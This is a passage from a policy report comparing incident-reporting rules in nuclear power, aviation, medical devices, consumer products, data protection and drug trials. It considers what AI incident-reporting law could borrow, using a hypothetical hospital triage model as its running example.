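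The NRC accepted part of the argument. In November 2022 NRC staff recommended removing six of the requirements, clarifying the advice on two and leaving the rest unchanged. They wanted to drop calls about events that are not important to safety, need no prompt action from the agency or are ones it learns about in other ways. The NRC also considered longer deadlines, and written reports in place of some calls. It estimated that the preferred option would save a net $8.1 million or so before discounting. The industry would get about $3.7 million of that, or around $39,000 for each of the roughly 94 operating reactors over the whole period of the analysis. That is a small saving for a company that runs a nuclear plant, though the institute had asked for much more than six deletions.

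The case for immediate calls depends on what the NRC does in the first few hours. Most events that require a call also require a written report within 60 days, so the agency would learn of them anyway. A call is valuable if officials might check that the reactor is safe, send someone or warn other plants. If they would do none of those things, the institute has a good case. This test is harder to apply to doubtful events, because nobody knows at the time whether officials will need to act.

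The petition nevertheless led the NRC to change its advice on some doubtful events before it had changed the rule. *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(ii)*, a supplement the NRC issued in September 2024, replaced the manual's section on degraded and unanalysed conditions and left out the sentence about doubt. If staff cannot readily tell whether such a condition is serious, discovery now occurs when they complete the evaluation that confirms that it is.

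The NRC then applied the new definition to the fuel-sipping case and reached the opposite result. The licensee would not have had to call after the first tests, because it needed further analysis to know whether the fuel was seriously degraded. The analysis showed that it wasn't, so there would have been no notification to retract.

For these conditions, the NRC now in effect lets licensees investigate before they report, with no fixed time limit. Licensees are supposed to match the speed of an evaluation to the potential danger, but they judge this themselves and have some reason to take their time. In the fuel case, a delay would have done little harm because the reactor was already shut down. A slow evaluation at a running reactor would be more worrying, although resident inspectors would probably hear about it.

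The NRC's reason was that the old approach could produce more notifications and retractions than other criteria did, which burdened both sides. It had examined data on retracted notifications, but the supplement gives no figures, so readers cannot judge how heavy the burden was. Without the share of calls retracted, the success of the report-if-in-doubt policy is also hard to judge. Too many retractions would suggest wasted effort, but very few might mean that licensees called only when nearly certain. Someone could count the retractions in the public archive.

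The wider rule is unfinished. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that the agency has merged it into a larger overhaul of reactor regulation under an executive order on reforming the NRC. In February 2026 the agency planned to publish the proposal on 7 May and the final rule on 23 November. By April, the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) listed 5 June for the proposal. It also lists Part 21 among the regulations covered, so the interim report could change too. The three telephone deadlines were still in force in July. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* shows that the NRC has also kept immediate notification for plants it licenses under Part 53, its new framework for advanced reactors.

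### What AI developers lack

A regulator could copy some of this quickly, such as the staffed telephone line and the database that keeps retracted reports, which mainly require money. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so the regulator could manage their calls. There would be far more calls if the duty also covered every hospital, bank and school that uses a model.

Written limits are harder to set for AI. Without anything like the accumulator's 78-hour limit, most AI events would require judgement, whereas nuclear licensees need it only for hard cases. A report-if-in-doubt rule would therefore apply to a much larger share of events. The law also does not station resident inspectors at AI companies, so a regulator would seldom discover an event that a company had decided not to report, and would know less about the system when a company called.

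Retraction would also be harder. The fuel licensee could withdraw its report because more tests gave a clear answer. In the triage case, further tests might never show whether the ranking did any harm, in which case a hospital that had sent a provisional report could neither confirm nor retract it. An AI regime that relied on retraction would need a third way to close a report, for events whose cause nobody can establish.

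## Aviation: fixed lists of events and protection for people who report

European aviation law settles many doubts in advance by listing the events that people must report. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, covers any safety-related "occurrence" that endangers someone or could do so if not corrected, including near misses. People must report an occurrence if it may represent a significant risk to aviation safety and belongs to one of four groups: flying the aircraft, its technical condition and maintenance, air traffic services, and airports and ground handling. Pilots could easily disagree about what "may represent a significant risk", so the regulation required the European Commission to draw up a detailed list.

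### Lists in place of judgement

The list is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015). Its annex on flying originally named 73 kinds of event, many of which require no assessment of danger. Pilots must report any rejected take-off, bird strike, emergency call or "level bust" (flying through the altitude assigned by controllers). They must also report straying from their track by 10 nautical miles or twice the route's required navigation accuracy, whichever is less.

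Nine of the 73 entries explicitly include a test of danger. For example, a pilot who enters wrong data into the navigation equipment has to report it only if the mistake "has or could have endangered" the aircraft or a person. Several other entries depend on words such as "severe" or "significant", so the list only reduces doubt about what to report.

When reporters no longer judge which events to report, regulators usually receive more reports of harmless ones. One question in *The MORs Code*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), came from an operator that had reported only take-offs rejected above 80 knots. The CAA replied that it now wanted reports of all rejected take-offs, and that each must give the speed. An analyst can then separate the dangerous cases from the routine ones, which the operator used to do before reporting. The CAA also wants reports of suspected bird strikes.

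The American list is much shorter. Under section 830.5 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. Airliners carry a device that orders the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. European pilots must report every such order, but American operators must notify the NTSB only if the aircraft was on an instrument flight plan and obeying the order was necessary to avoid a substantial risk of collision. Someone therefore has to judge how great the risk was.

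Lists are less useful to the companies that design aircraft. The Commission's entry on design is a single sentence covering any failure, malfunction or defect that has led or may lead to "an unsafe condition", so the manufacturer has to work out what is unsafe. An AI developer that finds a fault in its own model is in much the same position as an aircraft designer, while a hospital that uses the model is closer to a pilot.

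### Deadlines and follow-up

The duty to report falls first on individuals, including pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and ground crew. They normally report to their employer, which passes the report to the national authority or to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First report | The pilot, engineer or other listed person | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event |
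| Report to the authority | The employer | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event |
| Preliminary analysis and planned action | The employer, if it finds an actual or potential risk | 30 days after the first report |
| Final analysis | The employer, where required | In principle, three months after notification |

If both take all the time they are allowed, the authority may not hear about an event until six days after it happened. National governments cannot shorten the first step. EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* gives the example of a country that wanted reports within 36 hours, which the regulation would not allow.

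Doubt can still delay the employer's report. According to EASA's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014*, an organisation becomes aware of an occurrence when someone in it identifies the event as one that it must report. The 72-hour reporting period therefore doesn't start while the safety department is undecided. For a design company, the period starts when it identifies the unsafe condition. Similarly, under the NRC's 2024 advice, the reporting period starts when an evaluation confirms a serious problem. The fixed list limits the delay because it names events that are quick to identify, such as an abandoned take-off.

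The regulation has no equivalent of the NRC's retraction procedure, and there is less need for one, because a rejected take-off still happened even if engineers later find that nobody was in danger. Authorities review the risk classification stored with each report and can change it. They can also enter "unknown" in a compulsory field when they don't have the information, though they should avoid this where possible and complete the report later. The triage hospital could use a similar list of events, because it would never have to withdraw a report that recorded only that a patient's ranking was corrected by two levels.

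### Advice for doubtful cases

Some events still don't clearly fit any entry on the list. The UK CAA's *Occurrence Reporting for General Aviation* (2023), a leaflet for private pilots, including those who fly gliders and balloons, advises, "If in doubt, submit a report." The leaflet explains the shorter list that applies to simpler aircraft under the European reporting rules, which Britain kept when it left the EU.

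Private pilots can easily follow this advice without knowing which kind of report they are making, because mandatory and voluntary reports go through the same process on the same online portal. The difference still matters to a pilot who doesn't report, because failing to make a mandatory report breaks the law. Being unsure doesn't count in the pilot's favour, as under the NRC's old policy. In other guidance, the UK CAA asks people to report an event that meets the criteria even if they can't see how it affects safety.

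The CAA also addresses a problem from the triage case, where the hospital and the software company could each leave the report to the other. If several people or organisations were involved in an event, each should report its own part. For example, if a pilot enters controlled airspace without permission, both the pilot and the air traffic service must report it, because the CAA wants to hear both sides. Pilots should report even if they believe the CAA already knows.

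EASA advises organisations that hold several certificates to agree with their authority to send a single report, since duplicates add work for little benefit. Reports of the same event from different parties can still be useful because their accounts may differ, which is unlikely with a second copy from the same company.

Reports that look trivial on their own can together reveal a problem. Pilots at one small aerodrome kept entering a grass runway from the grass taxiway beside it without realising. After a significant number of reports, the CAA worked with the aerodrome on new signs and markings, and the reports stopped. In another case, engineers found cracks in an undercarriage bracket during an annual inspection. Their organisation reported the cracks, and the CAA contacted every registered owner of that type of aircraft and later published a safety notice. The second report was valuable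 mainly because other people were flying the same design, and a faulty AI model that many hospitals use is worth reporting mainly for the same reason.

### Voluntary reports and NASA's system

European organisations, national authorities and EASA must each also run a voluntary reporting channel. These channels accept reports of events missing from the mandatory list and of anything the person reporting thinks is a hazard, as well as reports from people who have no duty to report. Organisations must pass on reports of events that may involve a safety risk, but the 72-hour limit does not apply.

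The American voluntary channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), is older and more independent. NASA runs it for the FAA, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others in aviation can report anything they think affects safety, including their own mistakes.

Pilots have a good reason to report to NASA. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and the FAA sees it on radar. If the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it, the FAA can still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no FAA violation in the previous five years. FAA rules separately bar the agency from using the NASA report as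 evidence against the pilot, except for information about accidents and crimes.

This gives a pilot who isn't sure whether a rule was broken a reason to report, even with no duty to do so. Filing takes a few minutes and, like insurance, is valuable only if the FAA notices the mistake. In terms of the company's formula in the second section, a report to NASA adds almost nothing to the cost of disclosure and reduces the expected penalty. In most places, an AI company that reports its own fault can instead raise its expected penalty, because the regulator may learn of the fault from the report.

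NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can use it as proof of filing, and removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. It has received two million reports since 1975, about 40,000 a year on average, and well above that in recent years. At least two analysts with aviation experience read each report. They look first for hazards that the FAA or an airport should hear about at once, then choose a smaller number of reports to analyse in full, sometimes after phoning the author. Reports from different people about the same event go into one record.

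### Just culture and its limits

The protection in European law is based on "just culture", the principle that front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but can still be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. The CAA traces the idea to a sign in a Hawker aircraft factory during the Second World War, which promised lenient treatment for workers who revealed a fault and serious consequences for those who hid one.

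Under Regulation 376/2014, employers may not treat staff worse because of what they reported or because someone else's report mentioned them. Authorities may not use the contents of a report against those people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Governments must not start proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only through these reports. National databases may not contain names. Each country must also appoint a body to which staff can complain if somebody breaks these rules.

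The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. Nor does it cover a severe disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A person who had a duty to report an event and deliberately kept quiet should also lose protection, even if a colleague's report mentions them. This makes staying silent riskier than reporting honestly, as it was in the factory.

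The protection has gaps beyond those exceptions. National criminal law takes precedence over the ban on starting proceedings, so pilots may be better protected in some countries than in others. The ban also does not cover violations that come to light in other ways, such as through a complaint from the public. National law governs civil claims by injured people, although governments may extend some of the protection to civil or criminal cases.

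Even honest mistakes can have consequences. The CAA stresses that just culture doesn't mean "no blame", and it can require a pilot to retrain. It presents this as a way to restore competence, but a pilot who has to pay for extra lessons may see it as a punishment. At one air display, the flying director made a "stop" call over a safety concern, which automatically suspended the pilot's permission to display. The CAA restored it after a seven-day investigation, but a professional display pilot could lose a weekend's work even from a suspension that short.

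### Does protection produce more reports?

Danish air traffic control is probably the best-known example of protecting people who report. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that gave controllers confidentiality and protection from penalties for the incidents they reported. Reports are usually said to have risen from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than 900 in its first year.

Incidents can't have become sixty times more common in a year, so controllers must have become much more willing to report. It is less clear that protection was the reason. The Danish law also made reporting compulsory and punished controllers who failed to report, and the new system came with training and publicity. The figures compare one year with the next at a single organisation, with no comparison group that kept the old rules. They show that the package as a whole worked, so they are useful to a lawmaker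 who is willing to adopt all of it.

The effect of the European regulation is no easier to test. The Commission had to evaluate by November 2020 how far the regulation had reduced accidents and deaths, but the rules took effect in every member state on the same day, so no country could serve as a comparison. The rate of fatal accidents had also been fairly constant for a decade, which makes a small improvement hard to detect.

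Protection doesn't guarantee reports, either. The American railway scheme mentioned in the first section also put NASA in charge, and few companies joined.

Counts of reports are also hard to interpret, because people choose what to report and nobody knows how many events they leave out. If reports of a certain mistake rise from 100 to 300, the mistake may have become three times as common, or the share that people report may have risen from 10% to 30%. A change in the rules can also raise the count. British reports of rejected take-offs would have risen when operators began to include low-speed ones, even if pilots rejected no more take-offs than before. The end of reports from the grass runway is good evidence that the new markings worked, but some pilots might have stopped reporting.

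Flight data offer a better measure for some events. Many airlines record these data automatically, including every activation of the stall warning. Dividing the number of stall warnings reported by the number recorded would give the share that pilots report. According to EASA, Regulation 376/2014 doesn't cover automatic sources such as these, so the law doesn't produce this comparison. An AI company could make a similar comparison if its logs recorded every event on a fixed list.

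### Could AI law copy this?

An AI list would have to name events that staff can recognise before they know the cause. For the triage model, "any correction of two or more levels to a patient's ranking" would work. The hospital would report the nurse's correction whether or not the delay had harmed the patient, and the software company could see whether feverish patients kept appearing in the reports. Many corrections would be ordinary clinical disagreements, so the reports would need to be short, and software should probably send them.

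A list covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Aviation had decades of experience to draw on, while the abilities of AI models change with each new version. The EU keeps its aviation list outside the main regulation so that the Commission can amend it without a new law, and an AI list would need amending far more often. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining a legal duty with voluntary reports and reports from the public, because each misses things on its own. They also found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare.

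Aviation's protection for people who report is harder to transfer to AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes that the AI Act borrow aviation's non-punitive approach, but it also says that reports on AI agents would help assess liability and perhaps support court proceedings. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict if they depend on the same report. A company that expects its report to appear in court will have lawyers write it, and the engineers who could explain the fault may have little say.

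Aviation's rules would protect such a company less than it might hope. In Regulation 376/2014 a "reporter" is a human being, and most of the protections apply to individuals. The regulation also bars authorities and organisations from using occurrence information to attribute blame or liability, which helps airlines too, but it leaves civil claims to national law. In the invented example in the second section, lawsuits made up $400,000 of the $450,000 that disclosure would cost the AI company. Rules modelled on the European ones could leave most of that cost in place, in which case the company would still do better by keeping quiet.

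Lawmakers could go further and shield companies from civil claims, but this would hurt people like the triage patient. Passengers hurt on an international flight can generally claim compensation up to a set limit under the Montreal Convention without proving that the airline was at fault, so they rarely need the pilot's report. The triage patient may have to prove that the model was defective, and the company holds most of the evidence. A compromise would keep the report itself out of court but leave the logs available to her lawyers. She would then be no worse off than if the company had never reported. The company would get less protection than from a full shield, since news of the report might prompt her to sue. The same choice arises in American proposals for safe harbours.

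Pilots also want dangerous faults fixed for their own safety. An AI company's staff are rarely harmed by a bad ranking, and the company may lose customers by admitting to one. Aviation manufacturers are more like AI companies because they also report on their own products and face lawsuits, but their entry on the list is the vaguest. The best-known successes of aviation reporting come from pilots and controllers, so those successes are weak evidence about what a software company would do.

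Just culture would fit better inside the organisations. The triage nurse might admit she had trusted the ranking for ninety minutes if she knew the hospital couldn't discipline her for it, and an engineer who noticed the fault could report it without risking their job. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends clear protections for whistleblowers, though mainly to make AI companies more transparent. European aviation law goes further by giving employees in listed roles their own duty to report. If AI law did the same, it would be harder for a company to avoid a report by never reaching a conclusion, because the engineer who saw the fault would have 72 hours to report it whatever the company had decided.

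## Presumptions written into medical device, product safety and data protection law

A pilot knows at once that a take-off has been rejected, so aviation law can put the event on a list. A company that makes cots or stores customers' data often starts with only a complaint or a missing memory stick, and has to work out whether it points to a danger. Laws on medical devices, consumer products and personal data therefore include general rules for doubtful cases:

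| Rule | What the company must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | Any serious incident; an uncertain manufacturer "shall nevertheless submit a report" | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| US medical devices | Information that "reasonably suggests" that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | Usually 30 days |
| US consumer products | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product is hazardous; staff advise, "when in doubt, report" | 24 hours, after an investigation of up to 10 working days |
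| EU personal data | Any breach, "unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk" | 72 hours |

All four favour reporting, but differ in who has to prove what and in how they treat a company that made an honest mistake.

### A command: EU medical devices

The triage model would probably count as a medical device in Europe. Article 87 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The deadline is normally 15 days after the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious public health threat.

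Under paragraph 7, a manufacturer that becomes aware of "a potentially reportable incident" but is uncertain whether it must report has to do so anyway, within the same time limits. This is law, whereas the NRC's old policy on doubtful events was only advice. A manufacturer that has doubts and does not report breaks the rule even if the device turns out not to have been to blame. The time limit runs from when the manufacturer learns of the event, so the manufacturer cannot gain time by deliberating, as an aircraft designer can.

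Because the word "uncertain" describes the manufacturer's state of mind, a company that didn't report can claim it was sure the event did not qualify. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national officials, makes that claim harder to sustain. According to MDCG (2023), a manufacturer must treat an incident as serious unless it can rule out that the incident could have led to death or serious harm. It must also consider what might have happened in less fortunate circumstances, such as if nobody had intervened or the patient had been more vulnerable. If the triage nurse had caught the wrong ranking within minutes, the software company would still have to consider what could have happened if she hadn't. It could hardly rule out serious harm to a feverish 71-year-old, so it would have to report the near miss. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company that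 ignored it would have trouble defending its decision not to report.

Patients, nurses and doctors can also report to the authority, which must then inform the manufacturer. If the manufacturer thinks the incident was not serious, it has to explain why in writing, and the authority can require a full report if it disagrees.

A manufacturer commits no offence by reporting an event that turns out not to qualify. It may send an incomplete first report and finish it later, and the final version can conclude that the device played no part. However, a company that sincerely but wrongly believed it could rule out serious harm has missed a report that the regulation required. National law determines the penalty, so the same honest mistake may be punished more heavily in one country than in another.

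The regulation reduces the number of individual reports that manufacturers must file. They need not report expected side effects individually if the product information documents them, although they must watch for rising trends. If similar serious incidents keep happening and the manufacturer has found the cause or begun corrective action, the authorities can agree to accept periodic summaries. A software company whose model had made the same known error in 40 hospitals could then send one summary instead of 40 reports.

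The reports still create work for people other than the authorities. Private certification firms (notified bodies) check devices before sale and must consider safety data when they review certificates. MedTech Europe (2025), the industry's trade association, complains that some of these firms think they must review every manufacturer's report, which it says the regulation does not require. Its complaint is about duplicate reviewing, not the duty to report when uncertain.

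In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the device rules. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation had found that the existing framework caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the ordinary deadline for serious incidents would rise from 15 to 30 days. The shorter deadlines for deaths, serious deterioration in health and public health threats would remain. Paragraph 7 of Article 87 was still in place in July 2026, according to Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 87*. The AI Act borrowed several of Article 87's deadlines but left out paragraph 7.

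It is hard to say how many extra reports result from the requirement to report when in doubt. Manufacturers have been reporting to national authorities while the EU builds its common database, and a count of reports would not show which ones manufacturers sent because they were unsure whether they had to.

### A low standard of belief: US medical devices

The American rule sets a low standard of belief rather than giving a separate instruction for doubtful cases. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report information, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The information only has to suggest a possible link. Even an opinion can be enough, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile.

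Suppose a hospital tells a manufacturer only that a patient became seriously ill on a day when its triage model was in use. A European manufacturer that could not tell whether the model was involved would have to report. An American manufacturer could argue that it did not have to report because nothing yet suggested a link, but it would have to investigate the complaint.

The rules also differ on near misses. An American manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence "would be likely to" cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. In Europe, the manufacturer must report unless it can exclude serious harm. If the triage model ranked one patient in 200 too low and most of them recovered, the company might argue in America that serious injury was not likely, but it could not plausibly rule out serious injury, as it would have to in Europe to avoid reporting.

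In the United States, a device company also needs evidence to justify not reporting. The rule excuses a company that has information from which a qualified person, such as a doctor, could reasonably conclude that the device was not to blame. The company must keep that information on file. A company that honestly but wrongly decides not to report is therefore protected if its judgement was reasonable and documented. European manufacturers have no such protection.

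The American rule also tries to reduce the legal risk of disclosure. Under section 803.16, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.803.16*, a report is "not necessarily an admission" that the device caused the event, and the company may expressly deny that it did. This makes it easier for lawyers to approve a report about a doubtful event. But an injured patient can still learn of the event through the FDA's public database and sue using other evidence, so the protection is much weaker than keeping the report out of court.

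In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires hospitals themselves to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. In the triage case, an American hospital could therefore not leave reporting entirely to the software company. Under the EU regulation, governments need only encourage hospitals to make such reports.

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and has relied on summaries to reduce the amount its officials must read. Since 2018, manufacturers of many devices have been able to report some malfunctions in quarterly batches. An older summary programme let manufacturers report certain well-known problems outside the public database, so doctors searching it for a particular device could not see those problems. The FDA closed that programme in 2019 after journalists drew attention to it, then published the old data, which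 covered more than five million events.

### Advice: US consumer products

Most other products that Americans buy fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the agency about hazardous products, even if nobody has been hurt. According to CPSC's *How Can My Company Report a Potentially Defective or Hazardous Product?*, they must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury.

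"Supports the conclusion" is more demanding than "suggests", and "when in doubt, report" is CPSC staff advice rather than part of the statute. The web page that gives this advice carries a warning that the Commission has not approved its contents. The agency's handbook, as quoted in In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC Gets Aggressive about Failure to Report*, has a more specific version, "a company in doubt about whether a defect exists should still report". The handbook's reason is that a product can be defective even if the company designed and made it exactly as intended. A kitchen knife has to be sharp, for example, but one whose handle tends to break may be defective. The same difficulty arises with a triage model that works as designed and still ranks some patients too low.

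Ignoring the advice does not in itself break the law. The agency has to show that the company held information that triggered the statutory duty, but the rules on investigation make this easier. A company that is truly uncertain may investigate for a reasonable time, normally no more than ten working days unless it shows that it needed longer. After that, the agency presumes that the company knows everything that a reasonable and diligent investigation would have found.

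The NRC has little evidence when a licensee never investigated an event, but the CPSC can hold a company responsible for what an investigation would have found. Under the CPSC's rule, a software company that refused to examine its triage logs would gain nothing after the tenth day, provided the agency could later show what the logs contained.

A company with a reportable problem must inform the CPSC unless it knows for certain that somebody else has adequately done so. Confidentiality rules generally prevent the agency from telling the company what others have reported, so a company that is unsure has to ask its suppliers and customers, or send a report that may be a duplicate.

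Civil penalties apply only to violations committed "knowingly", but the statute treats a company as knowing what a reasonable person exercising due care would have known. A company that ignored complaints it received therefore cannot defend itself by saying it sincerely believed the product was safe. Since 2022 the maximum penalty has been $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations.

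In January 2023 Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, agreed to pay about $19 million, mostly for failing to promptly report a hazard with one of its treadmills. The company began receiving complaints in December 2018. By the time it told the CPSC, it had more than 150 reports of people, pets and objects being pulled under the back of the machine. One child had died and 13 people had been injured. The first complaint, about a trapped ball, might have left reasonable doubt about the hazard, but there was none by the hundredth. The case therefore shows that the CPSC punishes long delays, but not how it would treat a company that waited a month over two ambiguous complaints.

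The penalty was also small compared with the cost of acting on the report. When Peloton recalled the treadmill in 2021, it expected to lose about $165 million in revenue in one quarter. A company that considered only the fine would be tempted to wait, although waiting also risks more injuries and lawsuits.

Companies lose less by reporting a product that turns out to be safe because the CPSC generally may not publish what they report under section 15(b) unless it files a complaint, reaches a settlement, makes a public health finding or has the company's consent. Many reports lead to no corrective action because staff conclude that the defect is not a substantial hazard. The agency's reporting page doesn't give the proportion, and confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether companies send too many reports or too few. The CPSC has kept its advice to report when in doubt, which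 suggests that staff can manage the volume of reports.

In the 2000s the agency also tried a voluntary programme that replaced judgement with objective criteria. Companies reported whenever a product met the criteria, and in return had a safe harbour from civil penalties for late reporting (Arnold & Porter, 2008). This resembles aviation's fixed lists, and companies that followed the criteria no longer had to fear that the agency would later disagree with their judgement.

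### A reversed burden: EU personal data

Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, makes notification the default. An organisation that suffers a personal data breach must notify the regulator within 72 hours, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. A breach can be a theft, an accidental disclosure or a loss. The organisation must be able to show that a risk is unlikely. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't notify, so that the regulator can check.

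A hospital that emails one patient's triage notes to the wrong department, where a colleague deletes them unread, can probably show that the risk is negligible. It cannot show this if the notes go to a stranger who never replies, so it must notify. The rule is close to the information-forcing default discussed earlier, because the organisation must notify unless it finds out enough to show that the risk is negligible.

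The presumption in favour of notifying covers doubt about risk but not doubt about whether a breach happened. *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2022), from the European Data Protection Board, the body of national data protection regulators, treats an organisation as "aware" of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may investigate briefly before then. Once aware, it has 72 hours to notify the regulator and can send the details in phases. If it doubts whether the risk is high enough to require notification, it should err on the side of caution and notify.

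The Board also says there is no penalty for notifying an incident that turns out not to be a breach. In one of its examples, a company notifies the loss of a memory stick, later finds the stick misfiled in its own office and asks the regulator to amend the notification. Like the NRC's retraction procedure, this lets a company correct a report that proves to be a false alarm.

Wrongly deciding not to report is riskier. Michalsons' *EDPB publishes guidelines on personal data breach notifications* warns that failing to report may lead to a sanction under Article 83, which caps fines for this kind of violation at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators take good faith into account when setting the fine, since they must consider whether the failure was intentional or negligent, but it doesn't remove the violation.

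A company that notifies late can still be fined. In December 2020 Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for failing to notify and document a breach promptly, according to CookieLawInfo. Staff at the American parent company had recognised the problem several days before they told the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have known sooner. A hospital that relied on a slow software supplier could be in the same position.

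### What the volume did to the data rule

The reversed burden has produced a lot of notifications. The law firm DLA Piper's yearly survey of the EU and several neighbouring countries put the average at 278 a day in the year to January 2020, 363 in the year to January 2025 and 443 in the following year, or about 160,000 over that last year. Some of the rise must reflect more breaches and better knowledge of the law, so the totals cannot show how many notifications were unnecessary.

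Ireland received 7,781 valid data breach notifications in 2024, and about half concerned letters and emails sent to the wrong person. Most such mistakes harm nobody, but organisations often notify the regulator because they can't show that the recipient didn't read the message.

In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, the deputy head of Britain's data protection office said that its phone line was taking about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach did not meet the threshold for reporting. He complained that some organisations were over-reporting because they wanted to seem transparent or thought they had to report everything. But the calls also show how easily a regulator can resolve doubts about what a rule means. A phone conversation was enough to prevent around 160 needless notifications a week.

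### The proposal to reverse the default

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposed that organisations would have to notify the regulator of a personal data breach only if it was likely to result in a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. The proposal aimed to make it easier to comply with the GDPR. Some organisations, especially small ones that carry out little risky processing, had objected to some of their obligations.

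The longer deadline is the less important change. Tim Hickman, a lawyer at White & Case, welcomes it but expects it to make very little difference for most companies, because a first report will still contain only general information (White & Case, 2026).

The proposed threshold would reverse the treatment of doubtful cases. Suppose an organisation has 100 breaches and can show that 30 are unlikely to put anyone at risk. Another 10 are clearly likely to cause a high risk, and the remaining 60 pose a modest risk or a risk nobody can estimate. Under the current rule it must notify 70. Under the proposal it would notify 10, and the burden of proof would in practice move to the regulator, which would have to show that one of the 60 had been likely to cause a high risk.

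Many of the 60 would concern misdirected letters, and regulators would welcome not having to review them. But regulators would also lose a check on organisations' own risk assessments. The GDPR already requires an organisation to tell the people affected about a breach that is likely to cause them a high risk. A regulator that has been notified can currently decide that the organisation underestimated the risk and order it to tell them. If both duties began at the same level of risk, an organisation that wrongly rated a breach as modest would tell neither the regulator nor the people affected, and the error would go uncorrected unless somebody else discovered the breach.

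A less drastic reform could keep the presumption and make ordinary notifications easier to handle, for example through summaries like those for medical devices. But according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor backed both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in February 2026. They opposed the Commission's changes to the definition of personal data, so they were not simply approving the whole package. Regulators benefit from a lighter workload, but they have also read the notifications, so their support is the best available evidence that many were of little use.

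The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council kept the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline. The Council rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU portal where organisations could report one incident under several laws. It prefers a national entry point in each country, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Either version would help an organisation that doesn't know which authority to tell.

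The changes are not yet law. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such simplification packages before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026), but Lewis Silkin gives the target as the end of 2027. On 24 November 2026, negotiations still depended on the Parliament adopting its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the Council and the Parliament agree, an organisation that cannot show that a risk is unlikely still has 72 hours to notify.

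## What broad duties do to the number and quality of reports

The number of European data breach notifications has risen, but that doesn't show how many were worth sending. Finding out requires reading a sample of the reports or tracing what officials did with them. FDA officials have read a sample of reports from American drug trials. Banks file far more reports about suspicious transactions, but there are only indirect measures of how many are worth sending. Crash reports about driving automation are the closest precedent for AI, because carmakers and robotaxi companies have had to report failures of their own AI systems since 2021.

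### Drug trials: an audit of the reports

To test a new drug on people in the United States, a company files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. During the trial, the doctors treating the patients (the investigators) tell the company (the sponsor) about serious medical problems. The sponsor must report some of these to the FDA and to the other investigators testing the drug. The deadline is generally 15 days, or seven after a death, according to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016).

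The doubt is usually about cause. Patients in a cancer trial are very ill, and many would go to hospital or die even without the new drug. A sponsor that hears of a blood clot in one of them may not know whether the drug caused it, much as the triage hospital could not tell whether the ranking or the infection had caused the harm.
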